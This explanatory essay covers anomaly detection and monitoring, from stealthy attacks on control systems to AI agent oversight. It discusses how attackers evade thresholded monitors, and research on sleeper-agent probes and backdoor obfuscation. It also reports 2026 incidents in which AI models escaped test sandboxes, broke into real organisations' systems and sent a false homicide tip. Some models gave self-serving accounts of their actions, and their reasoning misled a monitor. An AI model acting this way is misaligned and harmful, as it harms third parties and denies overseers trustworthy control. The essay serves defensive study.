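A median dwell time of 14 days makes patient intruders seem less important than they are. Suppose that out of every 100 break-ins, 90 last 10 days and 10 last 400 days. The median is 10 days, but the short break-ins add up to 900 days of intrusion and the long ones to 4,000, so on a typical day about four out of five intruders present are patient ones. Recorded dwell times may also undercount patient intruders, because they leave out anyone who hasn't been found.

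Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, and Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that this leaves them unable to see how a long-term intruder got in or how much it reached. The median stay for espionage was 122 days, so under a 90-day limit the logs from the day of entry would have been deleted in at least half of those cases.

Keeping records for only a short time weakens detection as well as investigation. Evidence against an intruder who deviates slightly from normal adds up over time, but only if the monitor keeps it. An intruder whose activity produces a tenth of a bit of evidence a day produces about 36 bits in a year. A monitor that deletes everything after 90 days never holds more than nine bits, even if the intruder stays for five years.

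### Making normal behaviour narrower

Alongside the Volt Typhoon advisory, American agencies and their foreign partners published joint guidance on identifying living off the land and reducing the risk from it (CISA, 2024). In the advisory, the agencies tell organisations to record what happens in their applications and who gains access to them, to store those records centrally, and to search for signs of intruders instead of waiting for an alarm. These measures are still needed, as CISA (2025) has since announced another advisory on Chinese state-sponsored groups seeking long-term access to networks worldwide, this time for espionage.

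Mandiant similarly recommends keeping logs for much longer than 90 days and sending them straight to a central store, where they survive even if an intruder controls the machine that produced them. It also advises analysts to look at related events together instead of judging each alert alone, and to search authorised activity regularly for outliers. Kutscher also calls for moving from lists of known bad signs to models that flag departures from established behaviour.

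Defenders have responded to intruders who blend in by doing more anomaly detection, using more context and a longer history of activity. This is some evidence that such monitoring can help against a careful opponent. However, Mandiant, which recommends this approach, sells security services, and its figures do not show how much each measure shortens an intruder's stay.

Another recommendation is to give staff a fixed set of approved tools. This changes the base distribution of activity rather than monitoring it more closely. Suppose a company's employees use an administrative tool 100 times a day on 5,000 computers. One more use by an intruder would not stand out. If the company allows only ten administrators to use the tool, and only on their own machines, any use elsewhere is almost certainly worth investigating. The restriction lowers the false-positive rate and raises the detection rate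 at the same time, which moving a threshold cannot do.

Under this rule, staff lose some freedom to work as they like. The rule also would not flag an intruder who takes over one of the ten administrators' accounts.

### Hidden access and visible damage

The SolarWinds intruders took information, Volt Typhoon gained access, and Jia Tan nearly did. None of them caused a blackout or cut off a water supply while they stayed hidden. If Volt Typhoon had turned off the power in Littleton, the utility would have known something was wrong without a call from the FBI. These cases give some support to the view that staying ordinary limits harm.

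Espionage is an important exception. A stolen file usually stays on its owner's computer, so the theft can be very harmful without any visible effect. An intruder may also need to stay hidden only until the damage begins. Looking ordinary limits what it can do before then, but doesn't stop it from preparing to do more. If the agencies are right about Volt Typhoon, it spent five years nearly inactive to prepare for a few days of disruption, and it would hardly matter that everyone noticed the disruption.

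The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant before it was discovered in 2010. Machines break down for many reasons, so sabotage that resembles wear may never be recorded as an intrusion, and no one can tell from published cases how common it is.

### What a quiet alarm gives away

Engineers have calculated how much physical damage an attacker could do without setting off an alarm. In *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019) considered an automatic control system, such as one running part of a factory. A detector predicts the sensor readings and compares them with the actual ones. It combines the differences into a score z, roughly the sum of their squares, with each difference measured in units of its normal variation. If z exceeds a threshold α, the alarm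 sounds.

Sensors are never perfectly accurate, so z varies even when nothing is wrong. With p sensor readings, its average is p. A quantity that is never negative and averages p can exceed α at most a fraction p/α of the time, whatever the shape of its distribution. To guarantee a false-positive rate of no more than A, the operator can therefore set

α = p/A

With two readings and a rate of 5%, the threshold is 40. If the operator knows that the errors follow a bell curve, a threshold of about 6 is enough.

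Wrongly guessing the shape of the error distribution can lead to many more false alarms. In simulations by Renganathan and colleagues, the detector with the lower threshold gave false alarms 5% of the time, as intended, when the errors followed a bell curve, but about 30% of the time when extreme errors were more common. The detector with the higher threshold gave almost no false alarms in the first case and gave them 0.8% of the time in the second.

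The higher threshold lets an attacker falsify the sensor readings by a larger amount without causing an alarm. No alarm occurs while z is at most α, so the largest unnoticed falsification is √α. The table shows this limit for two readings, in units of their normal variation.

| False-positive rate | Largest unnoticed falsification if errors follow a bell curve | Largest unnoticed falsification if their shape is unknown |
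|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.5% | 3.3 | 20 |
| 0.05% | 3.9 | 63 |
| 9 in a million | 4.8 | 471 |

The last row uses the rate that the company with a million daily sessions needed for half of its alarms to be real. At that rate, an operator who knows the shape of normal variation gives an attacker only twice as much room as at 5%, while one who doesn't know it gives about 75 times as much.

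False readings matter because the control system acts on them, so Renganathan and colleagues also calculated a boundary around all the conditions an attacker could push the system into without setting off an alarm. The sum of the squares of the boundary's half-widths was roughly inversely proportional to the false-positive rate. Cutting false alarms to a tenth therefore made the region about three times as wide in each direction. The boundary is an outer limit, not a forecast of damage. Part of its growth comes from a wider allowance for natural disturbances, which they set by the same rate.

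The attacker in this analysis is deliberately powerful, with exact knowledge of how the system works and the ability to read and alter every sensor. The detector has no memory. Its score normally averages 2, so a score that stayed just under 40 would be easy to spot by averaging over a few minutes. The largest figures in the table therefore apply to monitors that judge each moment separately. Testing a detector only against random faults can also hide its weaknesses, because an attacker doesn't choose at random.

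### When gentler attacks do less harm

An attacker facing a detector with a longer memory has to choose between doing a lot of harm briefly and doing a little harm for longer. Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2018) studied this choice for traffic lights in *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks*. Safety devices usually prevent an attacker from showing green in two conflicting directions, but bad timing can still cause severe congestion. During a 2006 strike, two employees allegedly changed the signals at four intersections in Los Angeles, causing long queues near the airport and elsewhere.

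Laszka and colleagues simulated a single four-way junction. They trained a detector on a month of normal traffic, tested it for false alarms on another month, and simulated attacks that changed the signal timing by different amounts. The detector analyzed traffic in 48-minute windows. They chose a threshold that produced no false alarms during the test month, which gave gentle attacks the best chance of lasting.

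The gentler attacks lasted longer, and one that changed only 4.4% of the timing lasted about an hour. But the total number of vehicles an attack held up before it was detected always rose with the size of the change. Laszka and colleagues conclude that their detector can make stealthy attacks "essentially pointless in this example".

This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that staying close to normal behaviour limits the harm an attacker can do, but it comes from one simulated junction with steady traffic. Real traffic varies with the weather, roadworks and football matches, so a real detector would need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. The result also differs from what simple statistics would predict. Detecting a coin with a bias of 0.05 takes about 400 tosses, which produce 20 extra heads, while detecting a bias of 0.005 takes about 40,000 tosses, which produce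 200. If the extra heads represent harm, the smaller bias does ten times as much before anyone can be reasonably sure of it, in line with the square-root law for hidden messages.

The difference probably arises because traffic disruption isn't proportional to the timing error. A junction with spare capacity can absorb a small change almost completely, but a large change creates a queue that keeps growing. If the time to detection falls with the square of the deviation, smaller deviations reduce the total harm only when harm per hour grows faster than that square. Small thefts from many accounts don't meet this condition, because the harm is proportional to the amount stolen. For harm of that kind, a wrongdoer who takes a little at a time can take more in total before the evidence becomes clear than one who takes a lot at once.

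## What monitors can watch besides typical behaviour

A monitor that only counts how often things happen can detect small deviations only once they add up, and a wrongdoer may finish before then. A monitor could instead examine why someone took an action, how they arrived at it, and what followed. People who favour this approach accept that harmful actions can look normal, but argue that their purposes, causes and effects usually don't.

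People's purposes are hard to observe, so market regulators infer them from phone records and traders' other holdings. AI agents are easier to inspect. They work from written instructions and often write out their reasoning. Engineers can also record the activity inside the model and rerun it in the same situation to see whether it makes the same choice.

### What is normal for an AI agent

Most organisations still start by monitoring typical behaviour. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the security company Abnormal AI in which more than 81% of respondents said their organisations relied on behavioural anomaly detection to a major or extensive degree. But nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for AI agents, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective.

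About 76% of survey respondents kept baselines for people's sign-ins, compared with roughly half for AI agents. Yet about 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people. These answers are hard to reconcile, although non-human accounts also include predictable ones, such as those that run nightly backups. Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring, and the respondents were rating their own organisations, so the survey is better evidence of their confidence than of their ability to detect unusual behaviour.

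A base distribution is hard to estimate for agents because they often don't repeat themselves. An agent chooses steps that nobody specified, and may enter systems that the person who gave it the task never uses. One security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A monitor can compare an employee's logins today with years of earlier ones, but an agent created for one job has no history, so the monitor has to compare it with other agents doing similar work.

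Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, spread evenly over 500 kinds of task, so it collects two examples of each kind a day. If each kind has a million possible behaviours, then by the k^(2/3) rule from earlier the company needs roughly 10,000 examples of each, which would take nearly 14 years to collect. It will have replaced the model many times by then. It can group tasks or behaviours together to get an answer sooner, but that makes the baseline less specific, so harmful behaviour can fit inside it more easily.

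Pogorelec notes that a security team may need to know what someone asked the agent to do, whose permissions it used and how the action fitted the assignment. So even a team that only wants to know whether an agent's behaviour is normal has to find out its purpose.

### A filter in front of a reader

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, available to a limited group of customers, combines the two approaches. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a quick first layer that scans all traffic for statistical anomalies and a language model that then examines the flagged sessions. In one example, a user asks to see 100 items at a time, and an agent calls its inventory tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. This pattern is unusual, even though the agent may cause no errors and break no explicit rule.

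The second layer makes the base-rate problem much less severe. The company in the earlier example had a million sessions a day, and its monitor flagged 9 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a language model cleared 99% of the flagged harmless sessions and only 10% of the harmful ones, staff would receive about 100 false alarms and 8 real ones. About one alarm in 13 would be real, instead of one in 1,100.

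However, the second layer receives only the sessions that the first layer flags, so the two together can't catch a larger share of harmful sessions than the first layer does, however good the language model is. If harmful sessions look ordinary individually and the first layer flags 1% of normal traffic, it also flags 1% of the harmful sessions, which is no better than picking 1% of sessions at random.

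Adding a random sample therefore takes little extra work and guards against harm that the filter can't detect. It works best if the harm takes many sessions. If each session has a 1% chance of review, a wrongdoer who needs 69 harmful sessions has about a 50% chance of having at least one reviewed by the language model, compared with 1% for a wrongdoer who needs only one.

Another option is to choose sessions by what they involve instead of how rare they are. Google is working on letting customers describe anomalies in ordinary language and combine these descriptions with fixed rules. A company could then send the second layer every session in which an agent changes someone's access rights, even if this happens a hundred times a day.

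### Looking inside the model

The first layer could also examine how a model produced its output. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, proposed this in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that look normal but came from unusual internal processing.

The standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. The camera may show the diamond because the diamond is there, or because a thief has put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The model predicts the same picture in both cases, but for different reasons.

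The monitor starts with trusted cases in which the diamond really was there. It looks for an explanation of why the model predicted a visible diamond in those cases, in terms of which internal calculations mattered and how. When a new case arrives, the monitor checks whether the same explanation accounts for the new prediction. If the prediction now depends on a calculation that made no difference before, such as one that represents the photograph, the monitor raises an alarm, even if nobody anticipated the photograph.

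This could work on the cook who serves apricots to swing an election, if the cook is an AI system. Its choice of fruit usually depends on what is in the kitchen, but on polling day it depends on a forecast of how one person will vote. The monitor could flag this on the first morning, without knowing that there was an election, because the forecast played no part in earlier breakfasts. A monitor that counted breakfasts could not detect the change, because the breakfast itself is the same.

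Finding the explanation is the hard part. ARC has worked on "heuristic arguments", which would be less strict than mathematical proofs but still precise enough for a computer to use. Experimenters have mostly used simpler substitutes. One is ordinary anomaly detection applied to a model's activations (the numbers it calculates internally). Experimenters record the activations on trusted cases, work out their average and normal variation, and measure how far each new case is from the average.

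David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI tested many such detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). They used models trained to make systematic errors when the question contained a certain detail, such as a particular name, and tried many internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors distinguished these cases from normal ones very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They concluded that the methods might be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them. A defender who doesn't know what kind of harm to expect would also have trouble choosing the right detector.

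In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Fabien Roger and colleagues studied a setup closer to the diamond problem and got a similar result. They built four text datasets in which several measurements could all indicate success, either because the desired outcome had happened or because something had tampered with the measurements. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

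The most impressive figure comes from detectors that look for something specific. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied models that the company had trained to misbehave when they saw a certain trigger. A simple probe of the models' activations ranked a case of misbehaviour above a harmless case more than 99% of the time. The researchers cautioned that the artificial training might have made the misbehaviour unusually easy to detect.

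Ranking 99% of pairs correctly is also less useful than it sounds when harm is rare. Suppose the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width for harmful and harmless cases. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would catch about 83% of the harmful cases. The company with a million sessions needed a false-positive rate of 9 in a million for half its alarms to be real, and at that rate the probe would catch only about 16%.

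In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), Alex McKenzie and colleagues found that probes, which read a model's activations, performed about as well as medium-sized language models at spotting conversations that might lead to serious harm, with about a millionth of the computation. They suggest using probes as a first filter. Such a filter could flag a statistically common conversation for further review, which Google's first layer can't.

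Even with complete access to a model's internals, people may not be able to understand them. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano and three colleagues at ARC, describes a game in which an attacker changes a program so that it behaves differently on one secret input. The defender has the whole program and must recognise the secret input when it arrives. The paper proves that a defender can do this in a reasonable time if the program belongs to a class that is easy to learn from examples. For programs in general, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists. Luke Bailey and colleagues also showed in 2024 that a model's activations can look harmless when its output is harmful.

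The trusted cases are another weak point. If a model has pursued a hidden purpose from the beginning, that purpose contributed to its good behaviour too, and the monitor will learn to treat it as normal. Jia Tan made useful improvements to xz for 28 months before adding a backdoor, and may have had the backdoor in mind throughout. If so, a monitor that only compared Jia Tan's thoughts with those from earlier months might have found nothing new.

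### The intrusions of 2026

Several AI agents caused real harm in 2026, and their records can be used to test what monitors miss. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

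In each case, Anthropic had asked the model to find a secret hidden in a fictional computer network. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before the review. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the incidents before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

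The review had also missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August and found a fourth intrusion, from January. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from stopping. It then entered an outside system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it ran out of computing budget.

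Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts Claude reviewed. Even a reviewer with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would have raised about 92 false alarms.

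The behaviour was mostly conspicuous. To publish a malicious software package, for example, Claude Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just a test, but nobody was reading the transcript at the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of test transcripts.

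An internal research model came closer to doing harm that looked ordinary. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application with basic techniques. These are normal things to do in a hacking exercise, and Anthropic suggests this may be why one of its monitors would have blocked only 7% of the model's actions. The attack was harmful because of who owned the computer, and it was hard to tell from the transcript that anyone had been harmed.

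Harmful behaviour can also be too common to stand out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. An anomaly detector trained on those runs would have learned that such behaviour occurs in about a fifth of runs.

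These incidents are weak evidence about agents that try to look normal. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of its four incidents, and each model was pursuing the task it had been given. The incidents are much better evidence that people can miss obvious misconduct because they have more records than they can read.

### A false witness

On 18 July another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website offering information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, but doesn't name the organisations involved. The police confirmed receiving the tip, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

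Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the web page contained no description.

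To the police, this was a vague tip that any member of the public might have sent. Their system marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it, but nothing suggests that the system detected that it was false. In Anthropic's logs, the tip was obviously false because it came from an AI model, which can't have seen anyone on a street in Philadelphia. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

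The tip looked ordinary to the police. Another monitor would have found it conspicuous but hadn't looked. Better anomaly detection would not have helped the police much, because they needed to know who had written the tip. They would have learned more from a label showing that the message came from an AI agent than from any statistic about its wording.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can read a plan before the model carries it out. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that its surroundings were simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, and went ahead with publishing it.

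Anthropic later tested how its monitors would have handled the three incidents from July. One monitor, a classifier from its coding product, checks each action before the model takes it. Another, the offline monitor, reads transcripts afterwards.

| What the monitor would have done | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
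| Offline monitor with the model's reasoning: share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% | Incident flagged, share not given |
| Offline monitor without the reasoning | About 50% of actions flagged | Not given | Actions alone not flagged |

Mythos 5's reasoning made the monitor worse. The model kept writing that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor, which is also a language model, accepted this and treated the actions as permitted. But the monitor would probably have missed the incident with the internal research model if that model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning.

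An operator could run the monitor with and without the model's reasoning and investigate whenever either version raises an alarm. By Anthropic's figures, this would have caught all three incidents, though the operator would also get the false alarms from both versions. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports other research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue.

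Anthropic cautions that language models do not always write down everything they are thinking, and that more capable models may be able to subvert its monitors.

Developers can accidentally make the problem worse. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write what earns a reward instead of what it is going to do. Anthropic tries hard to avoid training on reasoning in this way, but in spring 2026 it found that configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to do so. It then froze changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the software.

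### Changing one fact and trying again

Investigators can restart an AI model from a chosen point in the record, change one fact and see whether its choice changes. Regulators can ask a human trader to explain a trade, but they can't rerun the trader's decision with different information.

Reruns could settle the case of the AI cook. Suppose investigators rerun the morning ten times, and the cook serves apricots every time. They then move the election to the following week, and the cook serves apricots about half the time. A cook who was indifferent between the two foods would serve apricots in all ten reruns only about once in 1,024 sets of ten. The results would indicate that the cook's choice depended on the election date, even though the original breakfast looked normal.

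Anthropic used this method on the July incidents. Opus 4.7 had known that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 had apparently acted because it believed its surroundings were simulated, but this stated belief turned out to be a poor explanation of its behaviour. Making it clearer that the surroundings were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

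The internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and in July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. When the investigators restarted the model from that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of reruns, so the original stop may have been luck rather than good judgement.

Asking the models was less reliable. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit it might have caused harm when investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answer. The early version of Opus 4.6 always answered that it had permission. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and found only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements might not match its internal state.

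Reruns are best for investigating an action that already looks suspicious. They take too many resources to use on everything an agent does, and the investigators have to guess which fact to change. If they had changed the weather instead of the election, they would have learned nothing about the cook. The model may also detect that somebody has edited the record.

### Watching what happens afterwards

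Outcome monitoring tracks results, such as patient deaths or missing money, so it doesn't require judging the purpose of actions or how normal they looked. It does require a record of results and an estimate of what they would have been without those actions.

A monitor that responds to harm can limit how far it spreads, but can't protect the first victim. When Mythos 5 published a malicious package, the public registry's own security systems removed it in less than an hour. By then, 15 outside systems had installed it, and the model had used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

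Comparing outcomes across enough similar cases can reveal harm even when every action looks ordinary. Suppose an insurer assigns claims at random to an AI agent or to its staff. Customers successfully appeal against 2% of the staff's decisions and 3% of the agent's. After about 2,000 claims each, the difference is about twice its standard error. The insurer can detect this difference without finding anything wrong with any individual decision. Without random assignment, the difference might only mean that the agent received harder claims.

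Monitoring outcomes can't help with something that happens only once, such as a close election. It also fails if the harm leaves no visible result, as with espionage, or if nobody measures the result that matters. The false police tip didn't affect any investigation, so an outcome monitor would have had nothing to detect, even though the same behaviour on another website might have been serious.

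Organisations can delay the full effect of some actions. A bank can hold an unusual payment overnight, and a software company can release an update to a few computers first. An outcome monitor can then act before most of the harm occurs. These delays slow down everyone's work, and they don't help with actions that take effect immediately.

### The costs of closer watching

Reading takes far more computing power than counting, which is why Google runs a statistical filter first and Anthropic passed only 2% of its 481 million transcripts to Claude. The amount to read will grow as agents do more work. A model can do most of the reading, but people have to decide what to do about the serious cases.

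False alarms are also a problem. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers would have flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three July incidents, including many before the models reached the internet, but the company doesn't use them in hacking tests because they flag so much permitted activity. People also become too ready to dismiss alarms. When automated monitors reported flaws in Anthropic's training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer.

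A monitor with clear instructions can be more selective. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state which targets and actions are in scope, and to give both the monitor and the model this information. The monitor can then check whether a target is on the list instead of assessing whether hacking is normal. This check would have caught even the internal research model's attack. Anthropic also reports that its new real-time monitors, which block attempts to escape a test environment, reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. Because it built them after the incidents, this is weaker evidence that they would catch other kinds of failure.

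Monitoring the purpose of actions also intrudes on privacy more than counting them does. Google's system requires customers to record an agent's input and output text, which in a hospital or law firm may include medical details or confidential advice. Keeping these records longer improves an organisation's chance of reconstructing a slow intrusion, but also increases the amount a thief could steal. Restricting who can read the records and having software read them first reduces the loss of privacy but doesn't eliminate it.

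Finally, models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it chose not to report full results from one set of tests on Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip, because the model had shown so many signs of knowing it was being tested. An operator who uses tests to learn a model's normal behaviour or activations may instead learn what they are like when the model suspects it is being watched.

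Models can also cause harm when they mistake a real situation for a simulation. Anthropic rebuilt the hacking exercise as a simulation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had indicated that the situation was at least partly fake. The results are hard to interpret because it was right, but models that reasoned the same way in the July incidents were wrong. Anthropic suspects that models may lean towards this conclusion whenever they are unsure, because much of their training takes place in simulations.

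After the false tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. As with limiting a powerful tool to ten administrators, removing the opportunity for misuse was simpler than detecting it. But without live access the tests are less realistic, so a model can more easily tell that it is being tested.
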